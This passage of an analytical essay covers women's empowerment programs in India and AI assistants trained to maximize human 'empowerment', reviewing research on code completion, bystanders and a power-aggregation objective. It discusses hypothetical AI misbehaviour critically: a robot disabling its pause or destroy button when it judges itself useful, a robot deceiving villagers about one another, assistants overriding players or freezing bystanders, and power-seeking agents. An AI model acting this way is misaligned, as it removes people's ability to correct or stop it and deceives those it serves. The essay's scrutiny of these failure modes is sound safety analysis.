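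However, it supports a weaker version of her claim. Prillaman found that the groups had limited effects on women's power at home. *The Patriarchal Political Order* notes of her later book that members were no less likely than other women to see men as natural breadwinners or better leaders. Women who apply for a subsidy card are also requesting something the state already offers, rather than challenging a landlord or a caste rule, as some Mahila Samakhya groups did. Attendance doubled from a low rate, so most women were still absent. Stanford King Center on Global Development's *Soledad Artiz Prillaman on helping women discover community* says the groups narrow the political gap without closing it.

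Groups that other organizations run may have smaller effects than Pradan's. In Bihar, where women have begun to vote at higher rates than men, Prillaman and Phillips (*When and how do women participate in politics in Bihar?*, 2021) found that membership in savings groups could not fully explain why the gender gap in voting varied from place to place. Voting also differs from petitioning a leader, and a woman can vote as her family wishes.

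Change at home may need a program that involves the rest of the family. Esplen and colleagues describe an experiment in Andhra Pradesh based on the observation that new incomes and activities can increase household tension. Performers put on plays and songs about marriage, mothers-in-law and the treatment of daughters, without blaming men or women, and whole villages began to discuss these subjects.

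Recent national figures suggest that life at home has changed slowly for women. TRIF's *Catalysing Gender Equality* (2026) finds that norms still restrict women's property, movement and decisions. It cites a 2019 survey in which women spent 289 minutes a day on unpaid housework and men spent 88. In 2023–24, 41.7% of women aged 15 and over were in the labor force, compared with 78.8% of men. National averages can't show what the women's groups achieved, because the figures might have been worse without the groups. But they are consistent with Prillaman's finding that women can gain influence in the village while their position at home stays much the same.

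### When a count replaces the aim

Officials can lose sight of women's power without opposing it. Empowerment takes years and looks different in each village, so it is much harder to measure than the number of groups. That number may be a good indicator at first, because women who organize often do gain influence. Once budgets or careers depend on it, the easiest way to raise it is to form groups quickly, with little training. The number is then a much weaker indicator of influence, but officials still report it as empowerment.

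Batliwala gives an example of the indicator becoming the stated purpose. A government Women's Empowerment Project argued in its documents that women's empowerment depended crucially on economic empowerment, so its main purpose was "to organize women into effective Self Help Groups". By that standard, the village in Karnataka with 50 groups and a queue of indebted women would count as a great success.

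Kabeer noticed a similar substitution in international policy. In the lecture that Rowe reports, she complained that women whom economists used to call "economically active" were now called "economically empowered". If a drought forces more women to take whatever work they can find, the new label makes their distress look like progress.

Refusing to measure empowerment is also risky. The description of *Measuring Empowerment*, a sequel to the World Bank sourcebook that includes the chapter *Empowering the Poor*, warns that policymakers will not take empowerment seriously if nobody can measure it. Mahila Samakhya seems to support this. It let each group set its own goals, which was probably one of its greatest strengths, but its defenders then struggled to produce evidence that might have protected its budget. Evaluators could have recorded a few things that members considered important, such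 as whether they could travel alone or get an official to act, without turning these measures into targets.

### A petition in bits

Information-theoretic empowerment is depoliticized by design. If a caste rule and a flooded road each keep a woman from the same four jobs, each lowers her score by the same amount, even though people made the rule and could abolish it.

It also has trouble with what Prillaman found. Suppose twelve women want a village leader to repair a well, and he will do so if at least eight of them sign a petition. We can calculate how much control one woman has over the repair, given what the other eleven do, and how much the twelve would have if they were a single agent:

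| What the other eleven do | One woman | All twelve as one agent |
|---|---|---|
| None of them signs | 0 bits | 1 bit |
| Each signs half the time, at random | 0.03 bits | 1 bit |
| All of them sign | 0 bits | 1 bit |

A woman can't get the well repaired if her neighbors never sign. Her signature also makes no difference if they all reliably sign, as with the forty borrowers and the moneylender. She has slightly more control if they sign at random, because her signature is the deciding one about 16% of the time.

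Treating the twelve as one agent doesn't help either. Together they could always have produced eight signatures, so their joint score was 1 bit before they had ever met. The savings group enabled them to use that power by giving them a reason to trust one another and a place to agree on a petition. Neither column shows this change, even though the well gets repaired in the last row.

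## Assistants trained to maximize the user's empowerment

Information-theoretic empowerment leaves out people's wishes and the politics around them. This may bother an engineer less than it bothers a critic of development programs, because a robot that understands neither values nor politics may still be able to estimate how many outcomes a person can bring about and act to keep that number high.

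### A replacement for Asimov's laws

In 2017 Salge and Polani proposed that robots do this instead of following the Three Laws of Robotics, which Isaac Asimov invented for his science fiction. Asimov's robots must not injure people or let them come to harm. They must obey people unless that breaks the first law, and protect themselves unless that breaks either of the others. Salge and Polani share these aims but doubt that anyone can build a robot that follows the wording, since even lawyers argue about what counts as harm. They replaced each law with a channel capacity:

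| Asimov's law | Replacement | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Protect people | Human empowerment | How far the person's actions can affect what she perceives |
| Obey people | Human-to-robot transfer empowerment | How far the person's actions can affect what the robot perceives |
| Protect itself | Robot empowerment | How far the robot's actions can affect what it perceives |

In one of their simulations, a laser stops a person from crossing a room, but the robot can safely block the beam with its body. If the person can reach 20 places on her side and 20 more beyond the beam, the robot adds exactly 1 bit to her empowerment by standing in the beam. Blocking the beam doesn't increase her empowerment while she is too far away to cross, and the robot reduces her empowerment if it stands beside her and gets in her way.

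In another simulation, the robot shuts down whenever a person comes too close, which reduces its own empowerment to zero. A robot that maximized only its own empowerment would therefore avoid people. Transfer empowerment counteracts this because it is highest just outside the shutdown distance, where the person can stop the robot by stepping toward it. Salge and Polani note that this kind of control is limited, because the robot loses whatever control the person gains over its position.

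They also describe a dungeon game in which a computer-controlled companion acted on a combination of these measures. When enemies threatened both the companion and the player, the companion saved itself first, which left the player with a minor injury, and then killed the enemies. Asimov's order of priorities forbids putting itself first in this way, but a player might well accept a small injury to keep a companion. In another version, the companion avoided standing in front of the player, who could shoot it. The programmers fixed this by having it assume that the player would not kill it. The method needs no knowledge of goals, but it worked better with this assumption about what the player wanted.

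Salge and Polani say that their proposal is not a complete account of ethical behavior. They treat it as secondary to the robot's job and think it suits short-term interactions best. A robot might stop someone from falling into a pit, but it would have to look much further ahead to account for the benefits of an environmental law, which takes away some freedom now to prevent damage later.

### Options in place of goals

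Most researchers who build assistants have tried to infer a person's goal from her behavior. *AvE* (Du, Tiomkin and colleagues, 2020) illustrates the risk of this approach with a robot that operates four doors. The person wants to go through door C, but the robot wrongly infers that she wants B and opens only that one. A robot that counts her options opens both B and C. It leaves door A closed because she can't fit through it, and door D because it leads to the same place as C.

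Money, health and free time are useful for almost any goal. AI safety researchers call this instrumental convergence, and usually mention it as a warning that AI systems with very different goals might all seek power. A more hopeful argument from 2022 is that, over a long enough period, the best plans for nearly all goals start the same way, by gaining knowledge, resources and influence. If so, an AI system could seek power for people instead of for itself, without needing a detailed model of human values. This might also be safer than fixing today's values in place, since people may later change their minds. The exception is short-term pleasures, such as an expensive dinner, which an AI system would have to learn about directly.

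*Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* proves that if an assistant maximizes a person's effective empowerment, she is guaranteed a certain minimum reward on average. The proof assumes that she tends to choose what serves her goal better, that she can eventually reach every state of the world, and that distant states count almost as much as near ones. It also assumes that every possible way of valuing those states is equally likely. This last assumption makes a wish to stand in one particular corner of a room as likely as a wish to eat, so we may learn little about the goals people have from a guarantee about the average goal.

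Critics of the hopeful argument objected that people want to use their options, which often means losing them. Suppose a woman has saved enough for any one of eight trips. Her empowerment score is 3 bits in each month that she waits and 1 bit in each month after she buys a ticket. An assistant that adds up her monthly scores gets the highest total if she never goes, and a longer horizon increases the advantage of waiting. Sometimes giving up options is also the whole point of an action, as when a protester chains herself to a tree.

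A short horizon can be just as harmful. Franzmeyer, Malinowski and Henriques (2021) tested an assistant in a simulated maze where another agent's reward lay at the end of a tunnel. The assistant blocked the entrance when it didn't plan far enough ahead, because an agent inside a tunnel has few places to go. With a longer horizon, it moved out of the way.

Another objection is that a high capacity can be useless to the person who has it. If a machine scrambled everything a woman did with an unbreakable code and used the result to decide the fate of the world, her capacity would be enormous, but she could not steer anything toward what she wanted. More realistically, some sequence of keys that you could type right now would unlock a fortune in cryptocurrency, so a naive calculation treats the money as practically yours. One can exclude such cases by counting only the outcomes that a person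 could work out how to reach. But the assistant then needs a model of what she knows and can figure out, which is much harder to get than a list of her possible actions.

Critics also worried that an assistant might try to change what the user wants. A woman who wanted only power would never use it up, so she would be easier to keep empowered than one who likes trips. Defenders replied that a very capable AI system would gain more by doing the work itself than by changing her desires. This offers little reassurance, because it protects her tastes only as long as changing them isn't worth the effort.

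### Two earlier algorithms

Du and colleagues gave their assistant a reward with two parts:

R = R_original + c × (the person's empowerment)

The first part covers general requirements such as avoiding collisions, and c sets the weight of the second. They tested it on a grid where blocks trapped a simulated person. Only the assistant could move the blocks, and it didn't know where the person wanted to go. These are the results when she started in the center with a block on each side:

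| How the assistant worked | Reached the goal | Average steps when successful |
|---|---|---|
| Knew the goal | 100% | 1.91 |
| Inferred it from two candidates, one of them right | 100% | 2.57 |
| Inferred it from two candidates, both wrong | 55% | 3.3 |
| Treated every space as a possible goal | 50% | 2.27 |
| Maximized her empowerment | 100% | 4.8 |

The assistants that inferred goals failed when they put a block on top of the person's real goal. She then waited beside it forever, which gave the assistant no new information. An assistant that maximized empowerment avoided this problem, but she took almost twice as many steps with it as with an assistant that had the right candidate goals.

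For real users, Du and colleagues needed a measure that was faster to compute, so they used the variance of the places where a person might end up. Variance can rank situations differently from a count of those places. Two destinations ten meters apart have a variance of 25, while eleven destinations spread evenly over the same ten meters have a variance of 10. The pair therefore ranks higher by variance, even though it offers 1 bit of choice and the eleven destinations offer 3.46 bits.

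Even so, the approach worked in *Lunar Lander*, a video game in which players steer a spacecraft to a landing site and usually crash. The assistant learned to steady the craft, and players landed more often, though not as often as with an assistant that knew the landing site. However, when empowerment had too much weight, the assistant tended to override the player and hover, because landing reduces the available options. If fuel were limited and the assistant looked further ahead, it might favor landing, because hovering would end in a crash. This reasoning doesn't apply to the woman with her savings, because staying at home doesn't lead to a comparable disaster.

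*Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* replaced the variance with an estimate of effective empowerment that works in more complicated environments. Its networks learn from recordings to distinguish states that followed a given action from states taken from elsewhere. If the two are easy to distinguish, the person's actions have a clear effect on the future, and the assistant gets a high reward.

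The method outperformed earlier ones on harder versions of the grid and also worked in *Overcooked*, a game in which cooks share a kitchen. But the tests don't show whether people would want such an assistant, because software played the human.

### From perceptions to states

Klyubin and colleagues measured an agent's effect on what it perceives, and Salge and Polani applied the same measure to a robot's human partner. Salge and Polani warn that the choice of sensors used to model the human strongly affects what the robot will protect. If a designer models a woman as perceiving only her own position, the robot will preserve her freedom to move but has no reason to avoid boarding up her windows.

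Du and colleagues instead counted the positions in which the person and the blocks could end up. *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* does not give the human and the robot separate observations. Both calculations leave out the person's own sensors and use the state of the world, which in practice means whatever the assistant can observe. This is simpler because nobody has to work out what the person sees and hears.

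But effects that she never notices now count in full, as with the button under the listener's chair. So do effects that she could produce only by guessing, as with the rewired lamp. If the person and the robot both perceive everything, human empowerment and transfer empowerment become equal. A designer can then no longer give human empowerment more weight, although Salge and Polani expected a bit of it to be worth more than a bit of transfer empowerment.

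In code completion, the gap between the state and what the programmer perceives is smaller, because the state is the program's text, which the programmer can read. But a programmer who accepts forty lines at once may not read them.

### Stopping at the decision

Coding assistants often suggest a long block of code based on a wrong guess. The programmer accepts the code and then has to repair it. *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (Ellis, Myers et al., 2025) introduces Empower, a method that trains language models to stop sooner.

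The method needs only finished programs. It cuts each one at a random point and trains the assistant to continue from there with the text that really came next. The important question is how much of that text to include. An untrained copy of the assistant estimates how likely each possible continuation is. It sees the program so far but not the problem that the program is meant to solve. Empower then picks the longest continuation that stays under a threshold η:

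i* = max { i : −log₂ p(next i tokens | text so far) < η }

A token is a word or a piece of one. Suppose a programmer has typed "for i", and the program continues with "in range(n". With invented probabilities, the calculation is:

| Next token | Its probability | Probability of everything so far | −log₂ |
|---|---|---|---|
| in | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.03 |
| range | 0.93 | 0.91 | 0.13 |
| ( | 0.99 | 0.90 | 0.15 |
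| n | 0.45 | 0.41 | 1.30 |

With a threshold of 0.32, the value used in the simulations, the assistant learns to stop after the bracket. The programmer then decides how many times the loop runs.

Ellis and colleagues link this rule to effective empowerment through an inequality:

I(next token; later text) ≤ H(next token)

The information the programmer's choice of token gives about the later text can't exceed the uncertainty about the token. If an observer could have predicted the token, the programmer's effective empowerment at that point was low. An assistant that writes the predictable parts should therefore bring her more quickly to the points where her choices matter.

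This link depends on several assumptions. The model's probabilities have to resemble the programmer's. The method also estimates uncertainty from a single example, the token she wrote. If she chooses between two tokens 99% and 1% of the time, the true uncertainty is 0.08 bits, but the estimate is 0.01 when she writes the common one and 6.64 when she writes the rare one. The calculation includes only the present choice, whereas the earlier algorithm added up later ones too. Training does not test whether the programmer has more influence afterwards.

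The inequality implies that effective empowerment is low when uncertainty is low, but empowerment can also be low when uncertainty is high. For example, whether a programmer names a variable "total", "result" or "answer" is hard to predict but makes no difference to what the program does.

### Simulated and real programmers

In the simulation, a language model called Gemma played the programmer. It had also written the 4,138 solutions that served as training data, so no human code was involved. At each turn Gemma accepted or rejected a suggestion and then added up to ten tokens of its own. Ellis and colleagues measured how many of 554 competition problems it solved. Their baseline was an assistant trained to produce the next 20 tokens, whatever they were:

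| Assistant | Success with the baseline | Success with Empower | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, 8 billion parameters | 7.0% | 17.6% | 151% |
| Qwen, 8 billion parameters | 8.6% | 17.8% | 107% |
| Qwen, 14 billion parameters | 8.8% | 17.0% | 93% |

The paper's abstract reports an average increase of 192% over a fine-tuned baseline, but these figures average 117%. When a larger Llama model simulated the programmer, the increases were 191%, 31% and 72%. In the case with the 31% increase, an untrained assistant limited to ten tokens did almost as well as Empower, with 19.8% against 21.8%.

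Empower had the highest success rate in every comparison, which is good evidence that it trains better assistants than the alternatives in this setting. The reason is less clear. Gemma was a larger model than any of its assistants, so Empower's assistants may have helped mainly by writing fewer mistakes into Gemma's programs. A run in which Gemma worked alone would have tested this, but the researchers don't report one.

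They also recruited 18 people, who each worked on one of two small Python problems, such as simulating a player on a grid with lava. Participants spent 25 minutes on the problem alone and then 15 minutes with each of two assistants, in random order and without knowing which was which. The comparison assistant was an untrained Llama model limited to 20 tokens, not the fine-tuned baseline from the simulation.

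| | Empower | Untrained |
|---|---|---|
| Participants who would enjoy it more | 78% | 22% |
| Participants who found it more relevant | 61% | 39% |
| Suggestions per person | 208 | 333 |
| Average length in characters | 43.6 | 82.2 |
| Suggestions accepted | 8.08% | 6.18% |
| Characters deleted per accepted suggestion | 9.56 | 12.91 |

Empower therefore made 38% fewer suggestions, and participants accepted them at a 31% higher rate. Participants' preference for Empower is unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.015), but the difference in relevance could easily be (p = 0.24). Participants still rejected over 90% of the suggestions from either assistant. They accepted about 17 from Empower and 21 from the other assistant, so Empower's acceptance rate was higher because it interrupted less, not because it was useful more often.

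People may simply like an assistant that makes short, infrequent suggestions. To test whether empowerment contributed to their preference, researchers could compare Empower with an assistant whose suggestions are equally short and infrequent but placed without regard to predictability. The published results cover preferences and editing, not whether participants solved more problems.

The threshold in this study was 4, because people in a pilot had preferred it. The assistant therefore trained on continuations with an estimated probability as low as about 6%, compared with a minimum of about 80% in the simulation. Ellis and colleagues say that their assistant "completes the obvious and no more", which describes the simulated version better than the one people used.

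### Predictable choices can matter

Empower treats predictable text as text that the programmer doesn't need to write. This is usually right for brackets and loops. But suppose a woman writes to her parents about a marriage they have arranged, and spends three paragraphs explaining why she doesn't want it. A language model might then give a 99% probability to "I will not marry him", so the most important words in the letter would carry only about 0.01 bits of information.

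Her refusal is predictable because her mind is made up, but a method based on predictability can't distinguish a settled conviction from habit or obedience. This may do little harm in a text editor, where she can reject the suggestion or write the sentence herself. But Ellis and colleagues also imagine agents that detect when a person would predictably take an action and take it for her. Such an agent could predict the vote of someone who has always voted for the same party and cast it on her behalf, but few people would say that she loses nothing as a result.

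Text that the model finds predictable may also differ from what the programmer intends to write. The predictions of a model trained on millions of programs mostly reflect what other people write. If a programmer has an unusual but sensible habit, the model may assign a high probability to the usual approach and complete her line that way. She can easily reject each suggestion, but she has to keep doing so, while a more conventional colleague can accept them by pressing a key.

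### Newer work and whole programs

Researchers have also begun to measure the empowerment of AI agents. Song, Gore and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) found that the effective empowerment of language-model agents closely matched their performance on web tasks. Ellis and colleagues acknowledge that training an assistant to increase its own empowerment would produce a power-seeking agent. *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (2025) shows that an assistant that works only for its user can also leave someone else with less power.

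A 2025 paper by David Abel and colleagues examines how an agent's empowerment can limit its plasticity, which is roughly how far its experience affects what it does. Sensorimotor AI's *Plasticity as the Mirror of Empowerment* (2026) summarizes a later talk by Abel on the work, including a proof that no agent can have the maximum of both. This is a reason not to push a person's empowerment to its limit, since people also want to learn from what happens to them, though it doesn't mean that every gain in one reduces the other.

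Code completion has become a narrow test because coding agents now write whole programs from a short request. Empower's rule is hard to extend to these agents because uncertainty adds up over a long output. Even if each token is 99.9% predictable, the total passes the stricter threshold of 0.32 bits after about 220 tokens and the looser one of 4 bits after about 2,800. An agent following the rule would hand control back at that point, whether or not it had reached a decision worth making.

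A designer could reset the count for each function or file, but the agent would then continue past any choice that most programmers make the same way. If most online shops store their customers' home addresses, the agent will write code for a shop that stores them too, and the user may never learn that she had a choice.

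## Empowering many people at once: bystanders and a fair aggregate of power

A hospital robot that assists a nurse shares the corridors with patients, visitors and other staff. If the robot always keeps a trolley within the nurse's reach, the trolley may block a patient's door. Most researchers who trained assistants to maximize empowerment gave them only one person to consider, and so could not have noticed this kind of problem.

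Yang, Cakmak and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *When Empowerment Disempowers*, added a bystander whom the assistant is not there to help. They designed four small grids and trained assistants on four objectives that don't require knowing the user's goal: an estimate of her effective empowerment, the variance that Du and colleagues used, and two measures of how many states she can reach. In one grid, all four assistants blocked the bystander's hallway with a box while helping the user. The user and the bystander were not rivals, and both could have stood on the goal at once.

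### How often bystanders lose power

Under their definition, an assistant disempowers a bystander if she has less empowerment with it than with an assistant that acts at random. They add up her empowerment over time, giving later steps less weight. If J is this total, her loss is

D = J(random assistant) − J(trained assistant)

and the trained assistant disempowers her if D is positive.

An expanded version of the paper, *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, reports how often this happened in 400 generated grids of 5 × 5 cells. Programs played the user and the bystander, each heading for its own goal. One kind of assistant maximized the user's empowerment, while the other inferred her goal and worked toward it. Neither had the bystander's empowerment in its objective. The table gives the share of grids in which each assistant disempowered the bystander, with 100 grids in each row:

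| What the assistant can do | Maximizes the user's empowerment | Infers the user's goal |
|---|---|---|
| Push boxes next to it | 43% | 49% |
| Push or pull boxes next to it | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box from anywhere | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander for three steps | 27% | 96% |

More capable assistants did not always do more harm. An assistant that can move any box has more ways to help the user, so it may rely less on those that get in the bystander's way. The objective made no significant difference in the first two rows but a large difference in the last two. When it could freeze people, the goal-inferring assistant repeatedly stopped the bystander when she tried to move near the user. Yang and colleagues suggest that it treated her movements as interference. The other assistant calculated the user's empowerment assuming that the bystander moves at random, so it had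 already accounted for her movements and had less reason to stop them.

The random reference may also explain part of the fall to 27%. A random assistant that can freeze the bystander will sometimes do so, which lowers the score the trained assistant has to match.

The reference also affects what counts as harm. In one grid, the bystander starts trapped in a corner by a box, and the assistant doesn't move it. A random assistant might have moved the box, so this counts as disempowerment, although she is no worse off than she would be with no assistant. In other grids, the assistant takes options away from the bystander. One assistant pushes boxes toward the bystander's goal and, since it can't pull them back, stands on the goal for the rest of the run. Another builds a narrow gap out of boxes and waits in it.

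We can't infer from these rates how often this would happen in a home or a hospital, because the program that generated the grids put boxes around the user and kept the remaining boxes away from the bystander's route. The user therefore needed help, and the bystander often had more to lose. The researchers' estimate of empowerment is also much narrower than channel capacity. It is the information that a person's next move gives about her position three steps later, if everyone, including her, moves at random after that move. On open ground with five possible moves, this is about 0.71 bits, compared with a three-step capacity of 4.64 bits.

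Yang and colleagues also prove a condition under which a bystander must lose power. Suppose an assistant makes η more moves than the random assistant that help the user but take at least δ bits each from the bystander. If everything else it does differently gains her at most ε bits, she loses at least ηδ − ε bits. For example, ten extra moves that each take 0.3 bits from her, offset by gains of at most 2 bits, leave her at least 1 bit worse off. The result comes almost entirely from adding up gains and losses, but it is consistent with the finding that two assistants with the same abilities can affect a bystander very differently in the same grids.

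One remedy is to maximize the sum of the user's and the bystander's empowerment, which the researchers tried in 110 more grids. An assistant that considered only the user disempowered the bystander in 106 of them. Maximizing the sum increased the bystander's empowerment in 52% of those 106 and made no significant difference in the rest, but the user was less successful at reaching her goals.

A sum also allows some bad trades. If the user's empowerment rises from 1 bit to 3 and the bystander's falls from 1 bit to 0, the total rises from 2 bits to 3, although the bystander has no choice left.

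### Power as the ability to reach goals

Heitzig and Potham (2025), in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, designed an objective that rules out this trade. They drew on welfare economics, which has long studied how to combine many people's well-being into one number, but they combined people's power instead. The objective was revised a year later.

They start with one person and one possible goal, which can be any event she might want, such as the repair of a village well. Her capability C is the probability that the event would happen if she pursued it. It depends on her mistakes and habits, what she expects of others, and how everyone else behaves, including the robot. Delay reduces it slightly. The robot neither knows nor guesses which goals she actually has, and instead considers a wide range of goals that she might have. Her power in bits is

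I = log₂ Σ C^ζ

where the sum covers all these possible goals. If she can reach eight different outcomes with certainty, I is log₂ 8, or 3 bits, the same as her channel capacity.

The number ζ (zeta) is greater than 1, so that reliable options count for more. With ζ = 2, four goals that she can reach half the time each add up to 4 × 0.5², or 1. One goal that she is certain to reach also gives 1, so in both cases her power is log₂ 1, or 0 bits. With ζ = 1, the four unreliable goals would give her log₂ 2, or 1 bit.

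Because C depends on how a person would actually behave, this measure can reflect what she knows. A working button hidden under a listener's chair adds nothing to her power, since she would not press it even if she wanted the noise to stop. Telling her about it adds 1 bit. To measure her power correctly, the robot needs an accurate model of her knowledge, which channel capacity doesn't require.

Unlike capacity, this kind of power can be negative. Suppose a student could visit a retirement-home resident at any of eight hours, and ζ is 2:

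| Who or what decides the hour | Channel capacity | Power |
|---|---|---|
| The resident | 3 bits | 3 bits |
| A fixed timetable | 0 bits | 0 bits |
| Chance | 0 bits | −3 bits |

This fits Schulz's experiment slightly better than capacity does, because residents who could only predict their visits seemed to benefit too. But it means a robot could raise a woman's score by 3 bits just by replacing chance with a timetable she can't change. She might welcome a fixed timetable for visits, but she probably wouldn't want her husband chosen for her, even if she could predict the choice.

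Heitzig and Potham derive much of the formula from axioms. For example, renaming the goals should not change a person's power, and goals that a change doesn't affect should not influence how the robot judges that change. Multiplying all her chances of success by the same factor should not change what the robot does. Because of the logarithm, a fully rational person's power over unrelated parts of life adds up. The axioms do not fix ζ, but Heitzig and Potham consider 2 a natural choice because the best and worst possible scores are then equally far from zero, as in the table.

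### Protecting a person's last choice

The next step combines everyone's power into a single number:

P = −log₂ Σ 2^(−ξI)

Here the sum is over people, and ξ (xi) sets how much weight the least powerful receive. With ξ = 1, two people have these scores:

| Power of each person | Total | P |
|---|---|---|
| 2 bits and 2 bits | 4 bits | 1 |
| 3 bits and 1 bit | 4 bits | 0.68 |
| 1 bit and 1 bit | 2 bits | 0 |
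| 4 bits and 0 bits | 4 bits | −0.09 |

Two people with 1 bit of power each score higher than a pair in which one person has 4 bits and the other has none. No amount of power for the stronger person would make up for the weaker one's last bit, because a person with 0 bits contributes 1 to the sum and keeps P below zero. Heitzig and Potham connect this property to the idea of minimal individual rights and choose ξ = 1 for that reason.

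Gains for other people can still make up for smaller losses. In a world without chance, a robot could take one option from a woman who has 100 if it gave two to someone else who has 100, or five to someone who has 200.

Even the protection of a person's last bit is limited when more people are involved. If three women have 1 bit each and ξ = 1, P rises when one loses her bit and the other two go from 1 bit to anything above 2. To protect her bit against any gains for k others who have 1 bit each, ξ has to be at least log₂(k + 1), which is 3 for seven others and about 20 for a million. A designer therefore has to choose ξ to suit the population's size, but a value high enough to protect one person in a city would also let tiny losses for the weakest outweigh almost any gain for everyone else.

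Each additional person also lowers P. One person with 2 bits gives a P of 2, two such people give 1, and four give 0. This does no harm if the population is fixed, but a robot that could influence population size would have a reason to prefer fewer people. Heitzig and Potham acknowledge that population ethics, and the question of who counts as human, might become a problem on a large scale.

The full objective also covers the future, and favors power that stays steady over power that is low one year and high the next. The robot takes higher-scoring actions more often, but does not always take the highest-scoring one. This is meant to limit the damage if the formula leaves out something important about power.

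### What such a robot would do

Most of the evidence about how this robot would behave comes from calculations in very simple models. One concerns the number of options it would offer. Channel capacity keeps rising with every extra option that leads to a distinct outcome, but Heitzig and Potham assume that people choose less accurately from longer menus. If β measures how accurately a person chooses, the best number of options is about (e^β − 1)/(ζ − 1). With β = 3 and ζ = 2, the results are:

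| Options offered | Chance that she picks the one she wants | Power |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 95% | 0.86 bits |
| 8 | 74% | 2.14 bits |
| 19 | 53% | 2.40 bits |
| 100 | 17% | 1.51 bits |

The robot would offer her about 19 options rather than a hundred, but she would still pick the wrong one almost half the time. Whenever ζ is 2 and the best menu is reasonably long, her chance of choosing correctly from it is close to one half. Raising ζ to 5 would shorten this menu to about five options and raise her chance to 83%, so the preferred setting of 2 may not suit people who dislike making mistakes.

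The robot would also sometimes ask for confirmation. Suppose a woman wants one of two actions, gives the wrong answer 10% of the time, and loses 1% of the value with each step of delay. If the robot obeys immediately, C is 0.89. If it asks her to confirm once and starts again when her answers differ, C rises to 0.96. A second confirmation slightly reduces C because of the delay, so one is best here, although Heitzig and Potham reported two for a similar case. The robot would eventually obey, because she has no power to reach a goal if her orders never take effect.

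The robot would also make binding commitments. It assumes that people plan for the worst action it has not ruled out, so it can increase their power by ruling actions out. If it has two unlabeled buttons for two different tasks, a woman can only guess which to press and has −1 bit of power over the task. Labels that the robot is bound to follow raise this to 1 bit. Gruber and Trickett had a similar idea when they suggested that the New Haven teachers might bind themselves to get the council's consent.

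The robot would generally divide money equally between two people. It would give someone the means to harm herself only if it estimated that she probably would not use them.

Other predictions are less welcome. The robot might do research whose results only it can understand, and so gain more power than the people it is helping. It might also mislead people about one another. Suppose twelve women need eight signatures to get a well repaired, but each expects the others not to sign. The robot could falsely tell each of them that the others had agreed. If they then signed, the well would be repaired, but only because the robot had deceived them. A possible remedy is to penalize the robot for differences between what people expect of one another and what the robot expects of them. This seems sensible, but a designer would have to decide how to weigh the penalty against the power that a lie could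 create.

### Pausing and destroying the robot

If the robot can disable its own controls, Heitzig and Potham predict that it will generally let people pause it but not destroy it, because a pause reduces their power only temporarily, while destruction would permanently remove its help. It would leave the destroy button working only if it expected people to be very unlikely to use it. It might disable even the pause button if it judged itself to be very empowering.

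A small calculation shows how easily this could happen. The woman in the earlier example has 3 bits with an assistant and 1 bit without it. A working pause button gives her one more bit in either state, so she has 4 bits while the assistant runs and 2 while it is paused. With one person, ξ = 1 and no extra penalty for uneven power over time, the assistant maximizes the average of −2^(−I). Without the button, this average is −1/8. With the button, it is −(1 − p)/16 − p/4, where p is the share of time she keeps the assistant paused. The button therefore improves the score only if she pauses the assistant less than a third of the time.

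If the robot adds d bits to her power, the limit is 1/(2^d − 1). A robot that adds 10 bits would disable the pause button if it expected her to use it more than about 0.1% of the time. The limit falls as the robot's estimate of its own usefulness rises.

This is a serious weakness because people want an off switch partly in case a system is wrong about how much it helps them, yet this robot would use its own estimate of its usefulness to decide whether they may have one. Heitzig and Potham warn that the robot's model of the world could be convenient but inaccurate, and they call for independent researchers to look for failures of this kind. A designer could make the buttons impossible to disable, but the protection would then come from that restriction rather than from the objective.

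### Planning for failure

To make people less dependent on the robot, Heitzig and Potham suggest having it assume a small chance at each step that it will start to act at random or even try to reduce human power. In a simpler version, the robot assumes that it may stop working.

In the earlier choice between doing a woman's work and teaching her, this objective with ξ = 1 makes teaching better once the risk of withdrawal exceeds one third, rather than one half, because the formula gives more weight to the case in which she has least power. A designer could encourage more teaching by assuming a higher risk than the real one, but people would then get less help while the assistant was still working.

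The assumption that the robot might turn hostile should also give the robot a reason not to collect passwords or other kinds of control that it could later use against people. It should make a destroy button more valuable too, since people would need one if the robot did turn hostile. The analysis of the buttons doesn't include the possibility of a hostile robot, so it is unclear whether the assumption would be enough to keep the destroy button working.

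### Structure in place of meaning

Heitzig and Potham focus on the aspects of power that a robot can reliably work out from the structure of its world model, such as which actions are possible and what is likely to follow from each. They say they are not trying to capture every aspect. They avoid learning people's actual preferences because these change and can't be fully identified from behavior. They also avoid a list of fundamental capabilities, which would be difficult to compile and would require a deeper understanding of what the items mean.

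The approach still needs some knowledge of meaning. The robot's model of people includes their habits, social norms and expectations of one another. Someone also has to decide what counts as a separate goal. If wearing each of the eight saris counts as a separate goal, choosing what to wear will again score higher than deciding whether to marry.

The only reported experiment with this objective so far involves one simulated person in a small grid, where a locked door blocks her from her goal. The robot does not know the goal and treats every open cell as a possible one. In all five training runs, it learned to fetch a key, unlock the door and move out of her way. The objective can therefore produce useful help without knowledge of the goal, but an experiment with one person cannot test how the robot divides power between people. The later revision adds proofs about the simple models but no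 new experiment. Heitzig and Potham say that tests with real people in large environments are crucially needed. An easier first step would be to run their objective in the grids that Yang and colleagues have made public, which already contain a bystander.

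## Conversations with Claude: measuring disempowerment in use

Hundreds of millions of people already use AI assistants trained to be helpful, not to maximize anyone's empowerment. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked for signs of disempowerment in about 1.5 million conversations with Claude, Anthropic's AI assistant.

*Who's in Charge?* came out in January 2026 and later appeared at ICML, a leading machine-learning conference. Mrinank Sharma, who led the project and carried out the analysis, and Miles McCain worked at Anthropic, so the company was studying its own product and had reason to hope the study would find little disempowerment. Raymond Douglas and David Duvenaud of the University of Toronto supervised the project. Both already thought the danger was real, and had earlier helped to write an argument that people could gradually lose influence over society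 as AI takes over more of its work.

### Three distortions

Sharma and colleagues study what they call situational disempowerment. A person is situationally disempowered to the extent that her beliefs about reality are inaccurate, her value judgments are not true to her own values, or her actions don't fit those values. By values they mean lasting principles, not passing preferences.

The paper's example is someone deciding whether to support a project that would clear a forest. In a reality distortion, an assistant might wrongly convince her that the land is degraded scrub. In a value judgment distortion, it might pressure her, without her noticing, into ranking economic needs above the forest she cares about. In an action distortion, she might keep her beliefs and values but, short of time, ask the assistant to write her public comment and submit one that doesn't express her position.

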